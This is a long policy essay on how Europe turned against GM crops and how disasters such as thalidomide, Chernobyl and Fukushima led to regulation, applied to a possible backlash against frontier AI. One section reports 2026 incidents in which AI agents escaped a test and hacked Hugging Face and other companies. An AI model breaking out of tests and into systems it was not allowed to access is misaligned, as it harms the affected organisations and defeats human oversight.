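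BSE had nothing to do with GM food, but it left many consumers doubting what officials told them about food safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Has New Beef With Biotech Foods* (2001). Peter Melchett, who then ran Greenpeace's British branch, played down this explanation for the opposition to GM food in an interview with Reuters Events. Polling gives him some support. In 1996, 33 percent of people in Britain, where BSE began, opposed GM food, compared with 69 percent in Austria and 58 percent in Sweden, according to figures from Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, reproduced in Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (2018).

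By 1999 opposition had risen by at least 10 percentage points in nine of the 16 countries surveyed. It rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, and it passed 50 percent in Britain. The social psychologist George Gaskell found that European attitudes worsened after newspapers began writing more about GM food, and that the amount of coverage seemed to matter more than its tone.

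The best-known scare came from Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen. In August 1998 he said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had stunted growth and defective immune systems, according to the farming news site FWi's *Review of work of GM scientist* (1999). The institute suspended him. The Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) concluded that the experiments were too flawed to support any conclusion. The GM potatoes had almost 20 percent less protein than ordinary ones, so some rats needed a supplement, and diet could have caused the differences between the rats. The people measuring the rats' organs also apparently knew which animals had eaten which potatoes.

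The review came too late to change many decisions. By May 1999, seven European supermarket chains had already promised to drop GM ingredients, according to the NZ Herald. A committee of British MPs accused supermarkets of "rolling over" in the face of hysterical press reports (FWi's *Government set to approve GM crops* (1999)). The first chain had acted five months before Pusztai's interview, so press reports about him cannot have started the move away from GM ingredients.

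### Why supermarkets were the decisive point

In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food retailer, said it would remove GM ingredients from all its own-label products by May 1. Walker (2019) describes the decision as his own, made as head of the company, in *Malcolm Walker Retail Week Columns*. By 1999 every British chain had promised the same, according to Levidow and Bijman (2002) in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*.

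Shoppers had little reason to object when GM ingredients disappeared from their food. Roundup Ready soybeans made weeding easier for farmers but didn't make food tastier or noticeably cheaper. An earlier GM product, a clearly labeled tomato purée that Safeway and Sainsbury's began selling in 1996, cost less than its rivals and sold well. Tesco refused to stock the purée because it saw no additional benefit for customers (Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*).

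Substitutes were also cheap. Chains could buy ordinary soybeans, many of them from Brazil, or use a different oil in their recipes. Retailers including Sainsbury's, Carrefour of France and Migros of Switzerland formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain together. Levidow and Bijman found that most non-GM products cost shoppers nothing extra. A common standard also meant the chains did not have to compete over whose food had the fewest GM ingredients.

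Tesco, Sainsbury's and Asda together had about 60 percent of the British grocery market in 2000, according to *Tesco and Asda act to phase out meat and dairy products*, a page on the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch. Campaigners therefore needed to persuade a few executives, and suppliers then had to follow. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the industry's structure a primary reason for the movement's success. In the United States, grain handlers and food processors were more concentrated than retailers, so pressure on one supermarket chain had less effect on farmers.

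Retailers had a reason to avoid GM food even if most customers were not worried about it. The Independent reported that in a survey by the research firm Mintel, 36 percent of consumers were concerned about GM food, but 78 percent wanted clear labels. A chain that sold labeled GM food risked losing some of the worried minority to a competitor and had almost nothing to gain from its other customers.

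Retailers found it harder to avoid GM crops in animal feed, because livestock eat far more soy and maize than people do and non-GM supplies were harder to secure. Tesco and Asda began phasing out meat from GM-fed animals in the early 2000s. In 2013 Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-operative stopped requiring non-GM feed for poultry because suppliers said they could not get enough of it. Shoppers could not see the change because EU law does not require labels on meat, milk or eggs from GM-fed animals.

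### The halt on approvals

A 1990 EU law required approval for every GM plant because of how it was made, whatever its characteristics. Each application went to all member states, which could object or ask for more data. According to Mohorčich, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave scientific papers to regulators in already cautious countries, such as Austria and Denmark. The requests for more data slowed the system until it stopped working in 1998.

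Governments had also lost patience with the European Commission, the EU's executive body. In January 1997 the Commission approved a GM maize that only France had supported when ministers voted. Austria and Luxembourg banned the crop within about two months. France then changed sides under pressure from protests at home.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing GM ingredients. They held 30 of the 87 votes among ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The Commission could still legally have approved crops itself when ministers failed to agree, but it chose not to override governments again. The EU approved no new GM crop or food until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

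### Labels, a trade ruling and national bans

The labeling rules of 1998 covered food in which a laboratory could detect GM material. The stricter rules that applied from April 2004 also covered ingredients such as refined oil, where no trace may remain, but exempted accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent. Labels were meant to give shoppers a choice, but they mostly led manufacturers to avoid GM ingredients. Levidow and Bijman had already seen this under the earlier rules, when companies changed recipes to avoid putting "GM" on their own brands.

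The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications and that six countries had banned approved crops without adequately assessing the risks. The panel did not judge whether GM crops were safe, and it left the EU's approval law in place. The ruling had little effect on what Europeans grew or ate, because trade law cannot require supermarkets to sell GM food.

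In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of an approved GM crop on grounds such as land-use policy or social and economic effects, without proving it was dangerous. Seventeen countries and regions of two others used the new right that year. The Commission also proposed letting countries ban the use of imported GM food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75, partly because it could have led to border checks within the EU.

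### What happened to farming and research

The EU allows farmers to grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it grows in Spain. Spanish farmers were planting roughly 100,000 hectares in the mid-2010s, about 0.05 percent of the 185.1 million hectares of GM crops planted worldwide in 2016.

Genetically modified crops kept spreading elsewhere despite Europe's refusal. The area planted worldwide rose from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to more than four times that in 2016, and has since passed 200 million. Growth slowed abruptly, from 44 percent in 1999 to 11 percent in 2000, and then stayed between 11 and 20 percent a year until 2006. Europe's rejection may have contributed, but growth would have slowed anyway once American soybean farmers had mostly switched to the modified crops.

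Europe had more influence over which crops companies developed. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-resistant wheat, partly because buyers in Europe and Japan had warned they would refuse American shipments containing it. Some of the world's largest companies had also cut their investment in agricultural biotechnology or sold the business in the late 1990s, according to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*.

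GM research in Europe fell sharply. Applications for GM field trials in the EU dropped by 76 percent between 1998 and the early 2000s, according to a survey for the European Commission. In the same survey, 61 percent of private companies said they had canceled GM research projects in the previous four years, blaming uncertain rules and an uncertain market. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing the technology's lack of acceptance in Europe.

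Protest could affect research even at companies that made no crops. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied German drug companies facing the anti-biotechnology movement. Protest weakened the managers who championed genetic engineering and made investment look riskier, and some firms moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. The drugs still arrived, partly from laboratories abroad.

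US maize exports to the EU reportedly fell 96 percent in a year because American farmers were growing varieties the EU had not approved. US soybean exports to Europe fell about 31 percent between 1995 and 1999, from 9.8 to 6.8 million tonnes. But the EU still imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly from countries where nearly all soy is now GM. Most of it goes to animal feed, so European farmers can feed their animals GM crops that many of them are not allowed to grow.

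### The dispute over Africa

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that Europe's rejection had kept GM crops from African farmers who needed them far more than Europeans did. European governments paid for aid programs that encouraged strict rules, European campaign groups spread warnings, and African exporters feared losing European customers. When he wrote, South Africa was the only country south of the Sahara that had grown GM crops commercially for years. His best-known example is Zambia, which refused GM maize as food aid in 2002 during a drought that left millions of its people short of food.

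Matthew Schnurr, who studies African farming, replied to this kind of argument in *Africa's Gene Revolution* (2019). He thinks the crops often suited smallholders badly because companies had designed them for large farms that could buy new seed and chemicals every year. Burkina Faso's experience supports his view. Its farmers adopted GM cotton in 2008 and got better yields, but the fibers were shorter and sold for less. The country's cotton companies began phasing out the crop in 2015 for that reason, without pressure from European shoppers.

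The two explanations are compatible, and their importance varies by country. Fear of losing European markets can explain a ban on importing grain, but not why companies invested little in staples such as cassava and cowpea, whose growers could not pay much for seed. European influence has also weakened. Nigeria approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019, and Kenya's government lifted a ten-year ban on GM food in 2022, although opponents challenged the decision in court.

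### How long the opposition lasted

Public opinion stayed negative for more than a decade after the supermarkets acted. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 61 percent of Europeans disagreed that the EU should encourage GM food and 23 percent agreed. In surveys on food risks, the share worried about GM ingredients rose from 62 percent in 2005 to 66 percent in 2010. In 2019, respondents instead picked their main concerns from a list, and only 27 percent chose GM ingredients, well behind antibiotic residues and pesticides. This suggests that GM food had become a less urgent concern, though the change in wording rules out a direct comparison with 2010.

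The cost of approval helped the opposition last. A 2011 survey for the industry group CropLife put the cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, including $35 million for safety tests and registration. The industry had an interest in a high figure, but approval in Europe could take many years. BASF applied in 1996 to grow a potato with altered starch, won approval in 2010 and withdrew the potato two years later. The EU's General Court annulled the approval in 2013. Few companies would spend so much money on a product that Europe might reject, so Europeans saw few GM foods with benefits that might have changed their minds.

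Gene editing gave supporters of modified crops a way to reopen the debate, because it can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 GMO law covered such plants. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026.

The new regulation creates two categories of plants, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. NGT-1 plants, which have a few changes that could also have come from ordinary breeding, will count as conventional once officials have verified them. NGT-2 plants, which have more complex changes, will still need risk assessment, approval and labels, and countries can still ban their cultivation. Neither kind may be used in organic farming. The European Parliament insisted on keeping herbicide-tolerant plants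 out of NGT-1, so a gene-edited version of the soybean that started the dispute would not qualify.

The looser rules also make it harder for shoppers to put pressure on supermarkets as they did in 1998. Seed bags will carry an NGT-1 label, but packaged food will not, so shoppers will have trouble telling which products to avoid. A supermarket could still use a public database of varieties to require suppliers to exclude the plants, but its customers would be less likely to notice whether it did.

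In late 2026 the regulation is in force, but the European Commission says it will not apply until July 17, 2028. Gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to strike down the regulation, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Eight companies and four farm associations have filed a similar case at the General Court, arguing that even small genetic changes can have large effects and that pollen will spread the plants into GM-free fields (taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*). Neither court had ruled by early December, and filing a case does not suspend the law.

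### Protected public or lost technology

People who think Europe protected itself point out that consumers bore a risk, however small, for somebody else's profit. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, defends the old rules on grounds of precaution and freedom of choice. There was also evidence of environmental harm. In British field trials reported in 2003, GM beet and rapeseed fields had fewer weeds and insects than conventional ones because the weedkiller used with them worked so well, though GM maize fields had more. American farmers have since had to deal with Roundup-resistant weeds.

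The evidence that Europe lost a useful technology is stronger on health than on farming. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. On farming, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 review of 147 studies estimated that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in poorer countries. But the National Academies found no sign that GM crops had sped up yield growth in the United States.

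The main disagreement is over what counts as a loss. Europe's existing farmers may have lost little, since insect-resistant maize is profitable mainly where the insects it resists are common, as in parts of Spain. But companies had less reason to develop disease-resistant potatoes or wheat without European buyers, and the loss is larger if those crops would otherwise have become available. Supporters of the bans can accept that Europe missed out on some useful crops and still hold that shoppers and voters were entitled to refuse them.

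## What a major AI disaster would change, and for how long

Europe turned against GM crops without a disaster, but disasters have led governments to restrict other technologies within months. An AI disaster could make AI matter to voters in a way that polls and protests so far have not. It would slow frontier AI only if governments restricted something developers need and kept the restriction after public alarm faded.

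### How a disaster leads to a law

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because researchers can judge only afterwards how much attention it drew. In his own work, he looks for effects over the following two years. An event may break a deadlock or speed up a change already under way, but it does not guarantee a new policy.

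John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that policy tends to change when officials see a problem, someone has a workable proposal and the political mood is favorable at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. These windows close quickly, so campaigners who already have a proposal do better than those who start writing one after the event. Birkland notes that opponents gain from delay because the debate moves from the shock of the event to the cost of the remedy.

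In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle in which public interest rises and fades. At first a problem exists but few people notice it. Then the public becomes alarmed and wants a quick solution. Next, people realize what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and another issue takes its place. But Downs thought that the agencies and laws created during the period of alarm usually survive it.

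### What decides the size of the reaction

A strong reaction to a disaster is more likely when the victims are visible, the blame is clear, someone has already drafted a remedy, and an organized group is ready to use the moment. Pollution from burning coal kills far more people than reactor accidents have, but seldom on a particular day or in a way that relatives can prove. Blame also has to fall on someone a law can restrain. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that natural disasters and industrial accidents can lead interest groups to mobilize, and that some groups then try to expand the issue while others try to contain it.

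These conditions may still not be enough. After the Sandy Hook shooting there were visible victims, a drafted background-check bill and national campaign groups, but the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

### Thalidomide, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies before its maker withdrew it in November 1961. Americans largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States.

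Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and his bill was in trouble. On July 15, 1962, The Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide. Congress passed a version of the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, less than three months after the article.

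The most important rule in the 1962 drug law, that companies also prove a drug works, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and companies had needed to show safety since 1938. The disaster helped to pass a remedy that predated it, but Congress dropped Kefauver's measures on prices, which the industry most disliked.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that companies introduced about 42 new kinds of drug a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The 1962 law explains only part of the decline, which began before it passed, and drug introductions also fell in Britain. But the law still applies more than 60 years later, and companies cannot avoid it by moving their laboratories, because it covers every drug sold in the United States.

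Italy reacted more slowly to the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986. In November 1987 Italians voted on three measures about nuclear power, none of which banned it. One removed the national government's power to choose a reactor site when local authorities could not agree. Between 72 and 81 percent of voters backed each measure, and politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. They had supplied less than 5 percent of its electricity, so closing them cost far less than it would have in France.

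A later Italian government passed a law in 2009 to bring nuclear power back. Then a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011, and in June about 94 percent of Italian voters rejected the plan.

Germany's response to Fukushima was among the fastest, although the accident was on the other side of the world. Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of German reactors only months earlier, but it ordered the oldest ones offline within days of the accident. On June 30 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to end nuclear power by 2022. The policy was familiar, because Social Democrats and Greens had passed a similar phase-out in 2002. The Greens were also gaining votes, and won control of a large state, Baden-Württemberg, 16 days after the accident.

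Japan, where the accident happened, never banned nuclear power. It had 54 reactors before the accident and none running by September 2013. A new regulator wrote stricter rules, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. By the end of 2025, 14 reactors had restarted, about a quarter of the original fleet.

| Disaster | Main response | Time to response | Situation at the end of 2025 |
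|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | US drug law of 1962 | Under 3 months from the newspaper report | In force |
| Chernobyl | Italian votes of 1987 | 18 months | No reactors running |
| Fukushima | German phase-out law | Under 4 months | No reactors running |
| Fukushima | New Japanese regulator and safety rules | 18 months | 14 reactors restarted |

These cases are famous because governments acted, so they cannot show how often a disaster leads to a lasting law. They are better evidence of what happens after a law passes.

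### Laws can last longer than the fear behind them

Germany closed its last three reactors on April 15, 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 percent of Germans said ending nuclear power was wrong. The phase-out law had lasted longer than majority support for it, partly because the owners had spent 12 years preparing to close their plants.

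Public support for nuclear power recovered in Japan too. In February 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found 51 percent in favor of restarting reactors, the first majority since the Fukushima accident. But safety reviews, lawsuits and the need for local consent delayed most restarts by more than a decade, even though Japan depends on imported fuel and its governments wanted the reactors running again.

A disaster that alarms people for a year could slow AI for much longer if it led to a licensing system or a new regulator. If it led only to hearings and promises, its effect would probably fade along with public attention.

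### The AI security incidents of 2026

The AI security incidents of 2026 are a partial test of what a major disaster would change, because they caused alarm but little visible harm. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, according to Hugging Face. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its systems had broken into three organizations, a Meta model hacked another company during a test, and Google acknowledged in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

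These incidents fit Birkland's definition poorly. Few people outside the affected companies suffered any harm, and the public learned of some incidents months late.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | July 23 | Not law |
| House bill on the security of AI agents | September 3 | Not law |
| White House accord with six companies | September 29 | Voluntary, with deadlines set |
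| Senate hearing on "rogue" AI | September 30 | No law followed |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation confirmed | September 30 | No formal action announced by November 4 |
| California lawsuit against OpenAI | November 16 | Allegations untested in court |

Members of both parties responded quickly, starting with the AI Kill Switch Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The September bill, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would set security standards for companies (Sabin (2026), *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Josh Hawley, who chaired the Senate hearing, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained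 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The White House chose an approach that needed no votes in Congress. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a safety accord. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on December 3, the companies committed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

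The controls are meant to prevent a repeat of July, when models entered computer systems they should not have. None of the commitments announced in December limits how much compute a company may use or when it may train a model. The accord may also have made a law less urgent by giving the administration an agreement to cite, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that officials were considering giving the accord legal force.

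Investigators have taken longer but can compel answers. In October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands, each more than 50 pages long, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

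California's complaint alleges more than 80 incidents and seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court order restricting how the company tests its agents could matter much more. Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over AI agents' apparent intrusions into banks, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*.

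### Whether the incidents slowed development

OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because its researchers had safety concerns, KTVU reports. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety had not improved enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

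The Anthropic delay is the clearest case of lost time, but it is hard to attribute to the public. Amodei described it as the company's own choice, but it came four weeks after the election and during the FTC investigation, so political pressure may have contributed. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day.

A six-week delay also offsets little of the recent speedup in AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the remaining 46 weeks of a year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay affects only one stage of development, so other research can continue.

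### What polls showed before and after

The best comparison of opinion before and after the Hugging Face breach comes from Quinnipiac University, which surveyed Americans in March and September. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about the same size, sampling error alone could explain the increase.

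Support for action was broad after the incidents. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In an October poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it, so their support fell short of what a ban on superintelligence would require.

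The incidents did not bring AI to the top of voters' concerns, which in late October were led by the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Most Americans were already worried about AI before July, so a disaster would probably change how much the issue matters to them more than which side they take.

### How a disaster could speed AI up

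A frightening event can also make a government want more of a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash program to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on it anyway, and the United States tested one in November 1952. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had a similar effect in 1957 because Americans saw it as evidence that they had fallen behind. Within a year the United States had set up NASA and the research agency now called DARPA.

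In both cases Americans blamed a rival country, and the technology looked like a defense. If a foreign government used AI to shut down American hospitals or power grids, politicians could argue that the United States needed better AI immediately. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent prioritized safe development over staying ahead of other countries, but they answered before any such attack.

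Military money would probably add less to AI than it did to the space program, since private investment in AI is already about $600 billion a year. Changes to permits could matter more. In an emergency, a president might open military land to data centers, speed up approval of gas turbines or override local objections, removing some of the ways opponents can now block projects. But the armed forces might also take chips and researchers away from general AI development.

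### Scenarios by victim and blame

| Who suffers | Who gets the blame | Most likely response | Probable effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies | The developer | Investigations and voluntary controls | Delays of weeks or months |
| Many ordinary people | A US developer that lost control of its system | Emergency orders, then new laws | Possibly a long delay |
| Many ordinary people | Criminals or terrorists | Limits on who can use powerful models | Small delay |
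| Bank customers | Banks and AI companies | Limits on AI agents in finance | Lower revenue, with little direct delay |
| Many ordinary people | A foreign government | Military spending and faster permits | Possibly faster development |
| People in another country | A foreign developer | Depends on politics at home | Uncertain |

The incidents of 2026 belong in the first row. Further incidents like these would give regulators more evidence, but Americans might get used to them.

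Deaths caused by a system that escaped its developer's control would be the most likely to lead to a lasting brake, because there would be visible victims and a company to blame. Other developers would probably argue that the failure was one company's mistake. Rival drug makers could have argued the same about thalidomide, but in 1962 Congress passed a law covering the whole drug industry. Trump could veto an AI law until his term ends in January 2029, but he might not want to after many deaths, and a Congress as united as it was in 1962 could override him.

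Such a law would depend largely on which proposals legislators had ready. At the end of 2026, those cover incident reports, audits, liability and emergency shutdowns. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to block the release of models that pose catastrophic risks, Lau and colleagues report. A limit on training compute has much less support in Congress. A six-month emergency halt would delay progress by less than six months if chips kept arriving and research continued, because developers would resume with more compute. A rule that every new model must pass a safety test before release could delay progress more over time.

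If criminals caused the harm, they would share the blame with the company whose model they used. Lawmakers could restrict access to powerful models, or ban developers from publishing models for anyone to download. Those rules could hurt companies that release their models openly, but they would not stop a developer from training a better model for approved customers. They would also come too late to contain any dangerous model that people had already copied.

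Stolen savings would anger a lot of people, but banks and regulators could limit the damage without restricting AI research. 24 Chasa cites a Reuters report that large US banks had already restricted outside AI agents' access to customer accounts. Customers who got their money back would also have less reason to stay angry than families who had lost someone.

The effects of a disaster in another country are the hardest to predict. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies could say that their reactors were safer than the Soviet design, and France kept building reactors while Italy stopped. Americans might respond to a Chinese AI accident by supporting a treaty, or by deciding that it was safest to stay ahead of China.

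## Does the comparison with nuclear power and GM crops hold for AI?

People who expect public hostility to slow AI often cite nuclear power and GM crops as precedents. Klee makes one of the most direct versions of this argument in *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, an essay he entered for a forecasting prize. He expected a widely publicized accident to do to AI what he thinks Three Mile Island did to nuclear power, with protests and regulation then delaying artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by decades. He put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 2 percent, compared with the prize sponsors' 20 percent. Supporters of AI use the same comparison as a warning. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* likens proposals for a data center moratorium to what happened to American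 nuclear power.

The argument has three steps:

1. The public turned against nuclear power and GM crops, and both technologies stalled.
2. The public has turned against AI.
3. AI will therefore stall.

The conclusion depends on the unstated premises that public hostility caused nuclear power and GM crops to stall, and that AI shares the features that made them vulnerable to it. Campaigners and supermarkets kept GM crops out of Europe, but slower growth in electricity demand probably did more than protest to end the American reactor boom. Jim Prosser, in an essay quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026), blames disasters instead. He adds that the industry had talked over the public for two decades, so it had not built up any trust by the time the disasters came. He writes that over a hundred planned US reactors were lost after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but only 71 planned US reactors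 were cancelled in 1979 or later.

Both technologies stalled in some places but not others. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* contrasts France, which embraced reactors, with the United States, Germany and Italy, and GM crops kept spreading outside Europe. At most, the two cases suggest that AI could stall in some countries. A stall in the United States would matter more for AI than Europe's did for GM crops, because the United States has most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters. But Americans may be less willing to restrict AI, one of their own leading industries, than Europeans were to refuse GM crops, a mostly foreign product.

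### Eight features compared

The social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects*, compared nuclear power, computing and biotechnology. He concluded that nuclear power differed from the other two, partly because it needed so much capital in so few places and because countries faced a yes-or-no decision about it. People could make many small choices about how much to use computers, so resistance was spread out and rarely went beyond particular workplaces or industries. AI is much like Bauer's computers for its users, but more like nuclear power for people who live beside its data centers.

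| Feature | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, visible sites | A few large plants | Scattered fields | Large data centers, but many of them |
| Upfront capital | Very high, with no income until a plant opens | Over $100 million for each new trait | Very high, but spread over many sites |
| Cheap substitutes | Coal and gas | Ordinary soybeans | Existing models for many users, nothing for competing developers |
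| Benefit the user feels | None, since all electricity is alike | Almost none for shoppers | Large for many people |
| Buyers who can refuse on the public's behalf | Utilities | Supermarkets | Schools, hospitals and public agencies, each for its own use |
| State and military interest | Strong in weapons, varied in power | Weak | Strong in the United States and China |
| Speed of change | Often a decade per plant | Years per approval | New models every few months |
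| Ability to move abroad | Other countries build their own plants | Farming and research continued elsewhere | Partial for data centers, easy for online services |

### Sites, capital and substitutes

The best reason to take the comparison seriously is that AI depends on huge sites, which people can vote against even if they cannot refuse AI at work. El Cronista reports that some industry figures wonder whether people oppose data centers because they are the physical form of AI. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Don't Snuff Out the AI Data-Center Boom*, Robert Bryce, an analyst who has tracked opposition to wind and solar farms for years, says he has never seen a backlash like the one against data centers.

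Wind and solar farms are a useful check on the comparison because, like data centers, they need land, local permits and grid connections. Hundreds of US counties and towns have restricted them, yet the country's large-scale solar capacity roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Solar and data center developers can pursue many sites at once and drop the ones that run into trouble, an option that a utility with one half-built reactor did not have.

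Reactors were vulnerable to delay because it often came after utilities had borrowed heavily to build them. At the time, American reactors needed one license to build and another to operate, so opponents could fight a finished plant, as they did at Shoreham. Data centers need no operating license, and opponents usually object when a developer asks for rezoning, before it has installed any chips. A refusal at that stage costs the developer little.

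Delaying a finished data center would be far more expensive. A one-gigawatt site costs at least $26 billion to build and equip, so at 10 percent interest an idle year would add about $2.6 billion, and the chips would also lose value. Opponents could come closer to the power that anti-nuclear groups had if they could reliably delay finished sites, perhaps through air permits for gas turbines.

Rejecting nuclear power and GM food required little sacrifice because substitutes were available. Klee notes that US electricity sales roughly doubled between 1979 and 2012, although no new reactor received permission to start construction. Utilities met most of that growth with coal and gas. A developer has no similar substitute for a more capable model if its competitors are building one. Ordinary users would lose less from a pause on new models because they would keep the ones they already have. This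 may help explain why Americans tell pollsters they want to slow AI but not stop it.

### Users, buyers and governments

The best reason to doubt the comparison is that people use AI in their everyday lives. OpenAI's billion or so users can see what AI does for them, while shoppers who bought GM soy could not see what genetic modification did for them. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* argues that Americans' nervousness about AI has not become widespread, focused opposition because they have already made it part of work, school and shopping. The November elections showed that opposition to data centers can be very focused, but people could vote against a data center and keep using chatbots. The columnist Matthew Yglesias is skeptical of AI executives who tell him privately that anti-AI populism will be a major issue in 2028.

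The writer Jasmine Sun thinks usefulness matters less. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a post on the blog precariatmusings, quotes her description of "AI populists" who see AI as a project that billionaires are forcing on everyone, and who don't care whether ChatGPT helps them personally. The blog's author doubts that most people have such a worked-out view. The Annenberg surveys partly support both, since frequent users think better of AI but oppose local data centers about as much as everyone else.

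Supermarkets could refuse GM food for millions of customers because they stood between the producers and the public. AI developers mostly sell directly to people and companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the businesses most like supermarkets, because their cloud services host other developers' models. But they have invested heavily in OpenAI or Anthropic, while supermarkets had no stake in Monsanto's soybeans.

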